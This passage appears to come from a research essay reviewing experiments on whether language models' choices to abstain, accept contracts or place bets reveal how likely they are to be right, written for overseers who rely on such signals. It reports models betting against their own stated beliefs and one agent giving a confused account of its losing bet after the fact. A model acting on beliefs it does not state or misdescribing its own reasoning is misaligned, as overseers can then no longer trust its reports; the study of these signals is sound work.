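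GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. That threshold would suit a penalty of about 3.3, though the prompt didn't mention one.

These choices did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well. A comparison of the two phases shows that GPT-4o gave up about 337 right answers to avoid about 229 wrong ones. Only at penalties between about 1.5 and 2.2 would its choices have scored better than both answering everything and abstaining on everything. At a penalty of 3.3, abstaining every time would have scored better.

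The third phase tested whether changing a model's activations would change its choices. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 27B's activations when it strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and when it preferred one only weakly. They then pushed its activations towards high or low confidence on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them without this intervention, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

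They attribute about two thirds of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But "confidence in abstaining" is the probability that the model gives to the fifth option, and raising that probability is nearly the same as making the model choose it. The experiment shows that something in Gemma's activations controls whether it answers, but it is weaker evidence that this is an estimate of being right. The accuracy of the answers Gemma gave fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, while the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%.

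In the final phase, each model was prompted to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, and to answer only if that chance was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Otherwise, it was to ask an all-knowing "oracle" for advice. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction exactly. At 80% confidence, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%.

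With the first version of this instruction, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their results therefore show that some models can use confidence to decide whether to answer when given a suitable prompt, but not how often models do so with an ordinary one.

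### Contracts that cost a dollar to fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. Before starting work on a contract, the model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. A model that accepted earned $1 if its code passed every test and lost $1 if it did not. It learned the result of each contract it accepted and could always see its total profit.

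The researchers drew half of the contracts from tasks that all the models in the original comparison could do and half from tasks that none of them could. They gave each model 512 sequences, covering every possible order of the two kinds. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would break even on average. A model with perfect judgment would accept half of the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

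In this design, a model's profit measures how well its choices separate tasks it can do from tasks it can't. If it accepts a share *a* of the tasks it can do and a share *b* of the others, its expected profit per contract is (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars. A model that accepts 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second earns an average of 20 cents per contract. Its choices have an AUROC of 0.70, and the expected profit in dollars is always the AUROC minus 0.5.

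Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and it roughly broke even. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. All the models remained overconfident, both here and when Barkan and colleagues questioned them at each step of longer coding tasks.

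The more profitable models earned more because they became choosier about which tasks to accept. They had barely improved at estimating which tasks they could do. Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance of success on most tasks it can do and 85% on most tasks it can't. With those same estimates, it would earn nothing if it accepted every task above 50%, because it would take both kinds, but it would make a profit if it accepted only tasks above 90%.

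Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' choices were consistent with their own estimates of success. At each level of accumulated profit, they looked for the threshold in the stated chance of success that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds matched nearly all the choices and implied that every model was risk-averse.

They conclude that the models chose roughly rationally but on the basis of estimates that were too high. There are two reasons for caution:

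- The models wrote the estimate and the choice on the same line, with the estimate first, so they may simply have made the choice consistent with the number they had just written.
- If a model accepts nearly everything, a low enough threshold will match nearly all of its choices, whatever it based them on.

If the choices really do follow the estimates this closely, they add almost no information to them.

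### Why the results seem to conflict

The contracts always had the same payoffs, so they could show whether a model prefers tasks it is surer of, but not whether it becomes more careful when the penalty for errors rises. RiskEval tested whether it becomes more careful. A model that answers whenever it is more than 60% confident, whatever the penalty, would do reasonably well on the contracts and badly in RiskEval.

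| | Wang and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | 0.1 to 100 points | None stated | $1 |
| Threshold | Model must work it out | Left open, then stated | Model must work it out |
| Feedback on results | None | None | After each accepted contract |
| Advice to hold back | In one of two prompts | Strong in the second phase | Strong |

The advice probably explains much of the difference. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions, with the threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

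Without the line, the models abstained 5.5 percentage points less often at the higher threshold, the opposite of what the rule requires. On up to 40% of the questions, one model made a set of decisions that no fixed credence could justify, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. Paraphrasing the rule also had a large effect, with abstention rates of 35% for one version and 10% for another.

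Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold in their last phase, so the model didn't have to calculate it, but Moon's results show that stating it is not always enough. Smaller models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon also told them the probability that their answer was right. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did use the threshold when Moon gave them that probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

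Models may make better decisions about whether to answer when they work in separate steps. According to Moon, the leading models tested in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* made better choices when they first answered, then estimated their confidence and then worked out the expected score. In the last phase of their study, Kumaran and colleagues instructed models to follow similar steps. RiskEval asked for everything at once, although its reasoning models could have worked through the steps unprompted.

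Feedback is a less convincing explanation. Some models became more selective as they received the results of their contracts, but GPT-4.1 received the same feedback and hardly changed. The instructions also told every model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of the advice.

The choice of models also matters. Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the threshold in the prompt. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, telling the models about the scoring raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. More capable models can evidently respond to the penalty for an error, at least when the prompt states the threshold it implies.

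### How much an answer under a penalty certifies

Even these models adjusted too little to the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which means that the number of wrong answers times the penalty L exceeded the number of right answers. The share of answers that were right was therefore below L/(1 + L). At a penalty of 9, the prompt told the models to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, but fewer than 90% of their answers were right. So a model's choice to answer did not show that its chance of being right met the threshold, as the same choice by a rational, well-calibrated agent would.

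The choice to answer can still be a useful signal. When given the line that offered "I abstain", Moon's models answered only 7 to 9% of the questions. When they had to answer everything, they got 35 to 61% right, depending on the model. The answers they chose to give were right 82% of the time at a stated threshold of 50%, 84% at 75% and 81% at 90%. The choice to answer therefore passed the prediction test, but an overseer would have gained nothing by raising the threshold.

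Moon also compared these choices with the probability that a model assigns to "correct" when asked whether its own answer is correct. When Moon used this probability to select the same number of answers, they were right 2 to 4 percentage points more often than the answers the models chose to give, a difference that chance could explain. A model's willingness to answer was thus about as informative as its assessment of its answer, with no sign that it was more so.

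An overseer who wants a particular level of reliability can apply the threshold herself. Moon did this after using questions with known answers to convert the models' assessments into probabilities. A 50% threshold released 46% of the answers, 71% of which were right, and scored clearly better than letting the models choose. But when Moon calibrated the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another with a 75% threshold, the result was worse than releasing nothing.

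She can also have the model answer twice, use another call to the model to compare the two answers, and withhold the answer if they disagree. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1.

Training with penalties for wrong answers can fail to teach a model which problems to decline. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small model that solved about 70% of a set of problems, so answering all of them would break even at a penalty of 2.34 per wrong answer. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1 to 3% of new problems. With four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It had learned whether answering raised its score on average, and no longer distinguished problems it could solve from problems it couldn't.

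Moon tried to teach a model the rule itself by training it on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a new threshold of 75%, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon also asked for a reply of a few words, it answered more than 90%.

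## Language models: experiments with play-money bets

The size of a model's bet could show more about its confidence than a choice between answering and abstaining. In a pilot study from December 2025, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Michael Todasco had language models bet an invented currency on whether other models had answered questions correctly. The largest bets were almost always right.

### Bets on other models' answers

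Todasco used 100 mathematics and logic questions, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime. Six models answered all of them. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) acted as bettors. They saw each question and a short description of each answering model, without its name, and predicted whether that model had answered correctly. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and the bettors learned the results after each round.

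Each bettor started with 1,000,000 coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction, at even odds. Its total stakes in a round could not exceed its current balance. Each of the three models played three times, which gave nine runs of 600 bets.

| Stake (coins) | Bets | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 644 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 1,710 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 1,879 | 89.1% |
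| 40,000 and above | 170 | 168 | 98.8% |

In nine control runs, the same models made predictions without betting. They were right 79.1% of the time, compared with 81.5% in the betting runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Besides adding bets, the betting prompt called the model "an expert gambler" who hoped to earn a lot of coins, whereas the control prompt called it "a careful forecaster".

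Todasco puts little weight on the gain in accuracy. He argues that the main benefit of betting is a useful signal of confidence, which a plain yes or no lacks.

### How much the stakes reveal

Larger stakes went with higher accuracy, so the stakes pass the prediction test. Their AUROC is about 0.62 when calculated from the four rows of the table, with two bets in the same row counted as a tie. Using the exact stakes might give a somewhat higher figure.

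Almost all the predictions in the top row were right, but leaving the row out lowers the AUROC only to 0.61, because it contains 170 of the 5,400 bets. An overseer who accepted only those bets would get just 168 of the 4,401 correct predictions. If she instead reviewed the 871 smallest bets, she would find 227 errors, compared with about 161 in a random sample of the same size.

Even if the 170 bets had been independent, two errors would be compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from about 0.1% to 4%. The bets were not independent, because all nine runs bet on the same 600 combinations of question and answering model. Several of the largest bets may have been on the same answer, in which case they won or lost together.

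Stakes could also track accuracy without any judgment about individual questions, because both rose between the first round and the last. The bettors' average balance grew from 1 million coins to 6.7 million over the four rounds, while their accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last. In the first round, a bettor could stake at most 6,667 coins per bet on average across its 150 bets. In the last round, the bettors won about 2.4 million coins each, so they must have staked at least 16,000 per bet on average. If a bettor had staked the same amount on every prediction within a round and raised that amount each round, its stakes would not reflect which questions were hard. With these accuracies, the stakes would still have an AUROC of about 0.58.

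Some of the answering models were also much easier to predict than others. Four of them got 90 to 97% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. A bettor that always backed the four strong models and bet against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the actual bettors. One Mistral run followed this rule on 575 of its 600 predictions.

An overseer could have done better by ignoring the stakes and trusting predictions about the three newest answering models more than predictions about the three older ones. Her AUROC would have been 0.66. One of the older models, DeepSeek R1, was as good as the new ones. If she had known that and grouped it with them, her AUROC would have been about 0.74.

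The first round offers some evidence that stakes contained information beyond the growth in balances. One Qwen run staked a single coin on every prediction in that round. The other eight runs finished the round with an average of about 1.61 million coins. Since none of them could stake more than a million, at least 81% of the coins they staked were on correct predictions, although only 76% of their predictions were correct.

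Another Qwen run doubled its balance in the first round, so nearly all its coins must have been on correct predictions. It could have done this without good judgment about individual questions. Ten maximum bets on strong models would have used up its whole balance, and there was a better than even chance that all ten would win even if it picked the questions at random. A better test would compare the bets that one bettor placed on the same answering model in the same round. Todasco has published the data, so other researchers could do this.

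An agent maximising expected coins would bet the cap on its surest picks and one coin on each of the others. With these bettors' balances, that would have meant around 850 bets at or near the cap, but only 170 bets reached even 40,000. The bettors spread their coins more evenly, which gave the overseer more to rank by.

The models were never asked to state a probability. The control runs produced only yes-or-no predictions, so the study can show that a stake is more informative than a bare prediction, but not that it is more informative than a statement like "I'm 85% sure". Asking for that would have added one line to the prompt. The bettors were also judging other models' work, and a coding agent that bets on its own patch may be less objective.

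### Bets on the model's own answers

The closest later experiment, though not a replication, is in Wang's *MIRROR* (2026), a set of tests of how accurately language models assess their own abilities. Sixteen models answered questions in eight fields and bet 1 to 10 points on each answer, again at even odds. Wang converted the bets to a scale from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities. The calibration errors ranged from 0.083 to 0.526. The squared error averaged 0.315, worse than the 0.25 a model would score by assigning 50% to every answer.

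These figures may make the models look less informed than they were. To maximize its expected points, a model that is 60% sure should bet all 10, which Wang's conversion turns into 100%. A model betting this way would seem badly overconfident even if its credences were perfectly calibrated. Calibration error also doesn't measure whether the larger bets were right more often.

Wang gave the models 200 of the questions again, asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 instead of a bet. This is almost the comparison an overseer needs, but Wang designed it to find out why the models answered more accurately under the betting prompt than when they saw the question alone.

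A different payment rule can give models a reason to vary their bets. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, charge each model an amount that grows with the square of its wager, much as the quadratic ticket scheme does. A model's best wager then rises steadily with how far it expects to outscore the others. A model that is 95% sure of something the others know equally well should therefore wager nothing.

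*DualStake* (2026) describes a related problem in training. Its method rewards a research agent in proportion to its stated confidence when the answer is right and penalises it by the same amount when it is wrong. This reward could push confidence towards the extremes, so the method limits it.

### Earlier wins, losses and the wording of the prompt

Todasco's bettors saw their balance after every round, so past results may have changed their stakes as well as their beliefs. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, using a simulated slot machine in which each spin was independent of earlier ones. Each spin had a 30% chance of paying three times the bet, so a player lost 10% of each bet on average and did best to stop immediately. Six models, all small or from older generations, started with $100. They bet $10 every time in some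 games and chose any amount from $5 to $100 in others.

When the models chose their own bets, the share of their balance at stake rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Part of the rise after a loss comes from the smaller balance, since a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of $90. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10% after a loss for this reason alone. The averages also count every decrease as zero, so bets that went up and down at random would appear to rise. The averages therefore do not by themselves show that the models were chasing their losses.

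The bankruptcy results are more convincing. When Llama 3.1 8B had to pick one stake of up to $70 at the start and keep it, it went bankrupt in 5% of games and usually stopped after its first loss. When it could choose a new stake every round, with the same limit, it played about 16 rounds per game and went bankrupt in 85% of them. Raising the limit further made no clear difference. Being able to choose again after a loss mattered much more than the size of the bets allowed.

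A coding agent that behaved like this would stake more on a patch because the previous one had failed. The overseer could guard against that by settling all the bets at the end of the day, so the agent doesn't know its results while it is still betting. This would remove any benefit from feedback, but Wang found little. After models received feedback on their answers in one field, Wang compared their later bets in that field with their bets in an unrelated one. On Wang's index of the difference, 10 of the 15 models scored within 0.03 of zero, including three that scored exactly zero, as they would if they always bet the same amount.

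The wording of a prompt can also change how much risk a model takes, even when the odds stay the same. In a second game, Lee and colleagues let models stop or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. Asking a model to set its own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Asking it to maximise its final balance had no clear effect. Models that set targets often raised them during play, so the targets did little to make them stop.

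Wang tried wording that should affect confidence more directly, such as claims that leading experts agree or that the question is trivial. Across bets and four other measures of confidence, the average shift was only about 3% of the scale. But Llama 3.1 8B's average bet moved by about 41% of the scale when the prompt appealed to authority. An overseer who uses a small model should therefore be particularly careful to keep the wording constant.

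Lee and colleagues also changed how much two open models bet by altering their activations. They took the average difference between a model's activations when it bet boldly and when it bet cautiously, after controlling for its balance and the stage of the game. Adding this difference to the activations made the model bet more, and removing it made the model bet less. Adding a different pattern, which they had used to predict how boldly the model would bet, had no such effect.

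The slot machine's odds never changed, so the bolder bets could not have reflected better information. The models may have wrongly believed that a win was due, or they may have become more willing to take risks. In either case, an overseer who used Kelly's formula to infer credence from the stake would wrongly take the bolder bets as evidence of better information.

### Bets against the model's own stated belief

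If stakes reveal what a model believes, its bets should agree with the probabilities it gives when asked. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, using 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured seven models' beliefs in two ways, by the confidence each model stated and by the probability it gave to answering "true" rather than "false".

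In a separate prompt, the researchers showed the model a market probability for the same event, gave it an imaginary $100 and required it to bet. They told it to maximise expected money in one version of the prompt and to follow Kelly's rule in another. They then compared each bet with the best bet given the belief the model had stated earlier.

Suppose the market probability of an event is 45% and the model's stated probability is 55%. Under Kelly's rule, the model's best bet is about $18 on "yes". If it bets nothing, it is $18 away from that bet, and if it bets $10 on "no", it is $28 away. Under Kelly's rule, most models were further from their best bets on average than if they had never bet, and also further than if they had treated every question as a 50:50 chance.

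A model might pick the side its own belief favours but bet the wrong amount, so Pal and colleagues also checked the choice of side alone. No model picked that side more than 79% of the time in any version of the test. In many versions, several strong models, including the GPT models, bet against their own belief more than half the time.

To check whether the models understood the bets, the researchers had them bet on a fair coin at odds that implied a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash placed the best possible bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small always chose the right side but got some amounts wrong by $8 to $21. Only Gemma 2 9B sometimes chose the wrong side. Bad arithmetic therefore can't explain the contradictions in the stronger models.

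The coin prompt gave the models more help, however. It contained two worked examples, one betting on "yes" and one on "no", while the sample prompt for the Metaculus questions contains only a bet on "yes". A model that tended to copy examples would bet on "yes" too often on the Metaculus questions, and the coin test would not have revealed this tendency. A fair coin also has a known probability, so the test can't show whether a model sticks to an uncertain opinion when it sees that the market disagrees.

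The experiment shows that the models' bets conflicted with their stated beliefs, but not which were closer to the truth, because the Metaculus questions were still open. Pal and colleagues also looked for a correlation between consistent betting and good calibration or accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.64, but with only seven models, none can be distinguished from chance.

### Defending an answer when challenged

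When a model keeps an answer that a user disputes, that is also a weak form of commitment. Pal and colleagues asked the same seven models questions about code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. They then challenged the answers with replies such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the model kept its answer. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "true" when asked separately whether its answer was true.

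The researchers sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers the model defended. A score of 1 means that the model defended a larger share of answers in each group than in the less confident group before it. Averaged over the four sets of questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.04. On the general facts, Llama scored −0.89, so it tended to defend its confident answers less often than its doubtful ones. The scores reflect only the order of the groups, so a model would still score 1 if the share it defended rose by just one percentage point from each group to the next.

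All seven models defended right answers more often than wrong ones, by 8 to 34 percentage points on average. As a yes-or-no signal of correctness, the decision to defend an answer has an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, close to what Kumaran found for models that could withdraw their answers without being challenged. The highest figure, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depends heavily on school mathematics, where the model got only about 19 of 1,000 questions wrong and gave up all of those answers. On the graduate-level science questions, it defended 43% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones.

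### Why bets and beliefs disagree here

Models' choices matched their stated beliefs much more closely in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, where each model wrote its estimate and its decision on the same line and had the same information for both. When Kumaran and colleagues asked a model to rate an answer, it also had largely the same information as before. It saw the same question and four options, plus its own answer.

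Pal and colleagues asked the model for its belief before showing it the market's probability, and the betting prompt then told it to form its own estimate. A model might say 55% at first, see a market price of 45%, revise its estimate to 40% and bet on "no". That bet would contradict its first belief but agree with its revised estimate. The bets did have some stable basis, because the sides chosen under the two betting instructions agreed closely, with a correlation of about 85 to 90%.

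In another test, the models estimated the chance that a patient had diabetes, then saw more of the patient's measurements and estimated it again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate was less accurate than the first. Other new information, such as a market price, might also make a model's estimates less accurate.

The bets on Metaculus questions also depended on small differences between a model's estimate and the price. If a model's first estimate is 5 points above the price, and its estimates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, it will back the opposite side about 31% of the time, even if every bet matches its latest estimate. The contracts, however, always broke even at 50%, and most of the models' estimates were well above that, so a 10-point change would seldom have altered the decision.

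But random variation cannot explain why some models bet against their stated belief more than half the time, because it could at most reduce the agreement between bets and beliefs to 50%. Something else must have pushed those models towards the wrong side, perhaps the worked example or a tendency to overreact to the market price.

A model's stated confidence and its choices can also disagree when it gives both in one reply. In RiskEval, the models' choices mostly did not reflect their confidence when the penalty rose, although Wang and colleagues found that this confidence ranked the answers about as well at high penalties as at low ones. The break-even point kept changing in both RiskEval and the Metaculus bets, which may be harder for a model to handle than the fixed one in the contracts.

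Researchers could separate these explanations by asking for a probability inside the betting prompt, after the price and before the bet. If the bets agreed with that second probability, the price must have changed the models' estimates. If they disagreed, the models would be failing to act on the probability they had just given. An overseer can avoid much of the problem by making sure the agent has the same information when it chooses its stake as when it states its confidence.

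## AI agents betting on real events

Once an event is over, researchers can check whether an agent's bet was right, which Pal and colleagues could not do with questions that were still open. Real events also come with a market price. An agent's stake should then depend on how far its own estimate differs from that price, so it may sensibly stake little on a result it thinks nearly certain if the market agrees. In 2026 several teams let agents bet on football, the weather, politics and shares, some with real money. None set out to compare how well stakes and stated confidence show whether an agent is right, but their results are relevant.

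### Four agents at the 2026 World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) comes closest to such a comparison. Four agents with web access forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. For each match, an agent gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw. It could then stake up to 100 virtual dollars on one of the three results. The researchers settled the bets at real bookmakers' odds, using the score after 90 minutes.

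The four agents bet very differently even though they made similar forecasts. All four named the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Their picks were right 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68% for the market's favourite. Their probabilities also correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99.

| Agent | Bets | Total staked | Bets won | Return | Correlation of stake with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
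| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | 67% | +10.3% | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | 51% | +8.0% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | 63% | +3.7% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | 33% | −18.1% | −0.20 |

A bettor who staked $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of 10%. Favourites did unusually well at this World Cup. Those that the market gave about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time.

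Grok's stakes mostly followed the probabilities it gave, so they added little information. Its larger bets probably won more often, because strong favourites win more often than weak ones, but they also paid less when they won. Its return was therefore about the same as the return of the bettor who staked $100 every time. The correlation between Grok's stakes and the edge it claimed was only 0.13, which chance could explain. This is weak support for Ding and colleagues' description of Grok's staking as Kelly-like, because a Kelly stake depends on the edge.

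### Did Claude make a mistake or look for an edge?

Claude staked slightly less when it was more confident, which can be reasonable. Before Germany played Curaçao, Claude gave Germany a 92% chance of winning and did not bet. A winning $100 bet would have earned $4, so the bet was worth making only if Germany's chance was above 96%.

The correlation may also be misleading. The study's public dataset, *wc2026 agents*, records an agent's confidence as the probability of the result it thinks most likely, even when it bets on a different result. Before France played Senegal, Claude gave France a 63% chance of winning and Senegal 16%, but staked $12 on Senegal. If Ding and colleagues used the recorded figure, they counted this as a bet made with 63% confidence. If they included only the 73 bets that Claude placed, a correlation of −0.20 could also be due to chance.

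Ding and colleagues blame Claude's losses on betting against the market. Claude bet against the favourite 58% of the time and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. ChatGPT lost 14% on such bets and Gemini lost 12%, while Grok gained 33%, though on only five bets. Ding and colleagues also write that agents did worse the more they bet against the market. This is true of profit in dollars but not of percentage returns, because ChatGPT bet against the favourite more often than Gemini and had a higher overall return.

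The losses are weak evidence that Claude had no edge. If each of its roughly 42 bets against the favourite had returned four times the stake when it won, Claude would have expected ten or eleven wins at fair odds. A 24% loss would then mean eight wins, and luck alone would produce eight or fewer about a quarter of the time.

Claude placed 15 bets in the first 18 matches and lost $181, about two thirds of its loss for the whole tournament. It lost $154 of that on favourites, so betting against the market was not its only problem. At the odds in the dataset, ten of the 15 bets had a negative expected return by Claude's own probabilities. For example, it gave Uruguay a 65% chance of beating Saudi Arabia and bet at odds that required about 68% to break even. After the match it defended the bet by citing "a genuine ~65% edge", confusing its estimated chance of a win with its advantage over the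 odds.

The bet on Senegal did have a small edge, since it needed only a 14% chance to break even. But with a bankroll of $100, Kelly's rule gives a stake of about $2, as Claude noted afterwards. Claude may have seen slightly better odds elsewhere for some matches, but it still seems to have looked for an edge on some bets and made many others without one.

Ding and colleagues describe staking as only loosely related to being right, but they do not report the correlation between stake size and winning, which an overseer would most like to know. They have published every stake and result, but nobody seems to have published that analysis yet. In Claude's first 15 bets, the average stake was $28.75 on the four that won and $25.64 on the 11 that lost. As a predictor of winning, stake size had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.58 for the probability Claude gave to the result it bet on. With only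 four wins, both AUROCs are compatible with guessing.

### Real money, mostly on the weather

Bets in virtual dollars put none of an agent's real money at risk. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. The models traded from 12 January to 9 March 2026 and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On Polymarket, a rival exchange where the models could search for markets, they lost only 1.1% on average over the last four weeks, though one of them never traded there.

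A model could raise its stake by buying more of a ticket it already held. Some models won more than 80% of the positions they had increased, and others less than 40%. This gap might mean that some models are better at judging when they are right, but it could also reflect the prices at which they bought. If a model adds to a position after the ticket has risen to 85 cents, it should win about 85% of the time even if it predicts no better than the market. Zhang and colleagues give neither the prices nor the number of these positions, and they report no significance test for the difference between models.

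The trading rules also limited how much a stake could show, because no model could spend more than 15% of its account on one market. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, giving the example of a 90% likely event that the market prices at 60 cents. Under Kelly's rule, a model that estimated the probability correctly would stake 75% of its account. If it thought the event only 66% likely, it would stake 15%. With the limit, it would stake 15% in both cases.

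Weather markets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, so the results mostly show how well the models bet on temperatures and snowfall. Such bets are often related, so several can lose at once. On 11 February, Grok 4.20's account fell 9% in about five hours when a group of related positions lost value.

Grok 4.20's trading record also changed greatly between runs. In an earlier 23-day run, it gained an average of $64 when it was right and lost $3 when it was wrong. This looks like betting heavily only when right, but buying cheap contracts or selling losing positions early could also produce it. In the main run, its largest single loss was $928, far more than any other model's.

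### When instructions or code set the stake

A stake shows how confident an agent is only if the agent chooses it. In KellyBench, Grady and colleagues had five models each bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times. The models might remember the real results, so the researchers told them to build a statistical model of football and follow its recommendations. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but still based its bet on its statistical model. It must have been almost certain of the result, but its stake depended on a program that didn't have the result.

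Every model lost money on average.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

The main reason was that their probabilities were less accurate than the market's on the bets they placed. They also often failed to stake the amounts they had planned. In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly's formula and never used it. One of these runs ended with Kimi K2.5 accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton, so an overseer would have been wrong to take that stake as a sign of near certainty.

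Some changes in stake did reflect judgment. In one run, GPT-5.4 cut its bets to pennies after concluding that it had no edge. The rules required at least one bet on every matchday, so penny bets were as close as it could get to abstaining. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 went from staking 25% of the Kelly amount to 15% after a series of losses. It had become more cautious, but an overseer could have mistaken the change for doubt about each later bet.

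Users' settings can matter too. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied agents that traded cryptocurrency contracts for their users from June to August 2026. The agents used *leverage*, which means taking positions larger than the money behind them. Their median leverage was five times at every level of volatility, so they did not take smaller positions when prices were swinging more. Users could set how boldly their agents traded. The exchange liquidates a position, or closes it, when losses have used up the money behind it, and one setting accounted for 11% of the holdings but 62% of the liquidations. Neither these agents nor an earlier group of 3,505 accounts showed any skill at predicting which way prices would move.

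In other systems, the developers calculate the stake from the agent's stated confidence. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), for example, a program stakes a share of each agent's wealth equal to the agent's stated confidence minus the market price. An overseer who already knows the stated confidence, the price and the agent's wealth learns nothing more from such a stake. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that trading systems often use stated confidence to set position sizes. It also reports that stated confidence did not track performance in Alpha Arena, a trading contest between language models.

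### The same forecasts under different staking rules

Researchers can separate the effect of staking from forecast quality by keeping the forecasts fixed. Gu and colleagues did this with 94,453 forecasts from 18 models about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The table gives the return on three models' forecasts under five staking rules. Gemini and GPT-5.5 each used one of several prompts.

| Staking rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
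|---|---|---|---|
| Buy tickets in proportion to the edge | +39% | +29% | +17% |
| Scale stakes by the ratio of edge to odds | +15% | +12% | +8% |
| Concentrate money on the largest edges | +9% | +2% | +4% |
| Stake less on larger edges | 0% | −5% | −2% |
| Full Kelly | −100% | −100% | −100% |

A full Kelly bettor stakes nearly everything when a forecast is nearly certain, so it can lose almost all its money on a single confident mistake. The outcome also depends heavily on luck. Full Kelly staking on GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts multiplied the money more than twelvefold, but the range of plausible results included an almost total loss. A model's return is therefore weak evidence of how good its forecasts are unless the reader also knows the staking rule.

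The forecasts have improved. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all slightly more accurate than the market in this comparison, while none of the World Cup agents had a better Brier score than the market. But accuracy and profit still didn't always go together. GPT-5.5 made money under the best rule even though it was less accurate than the market.

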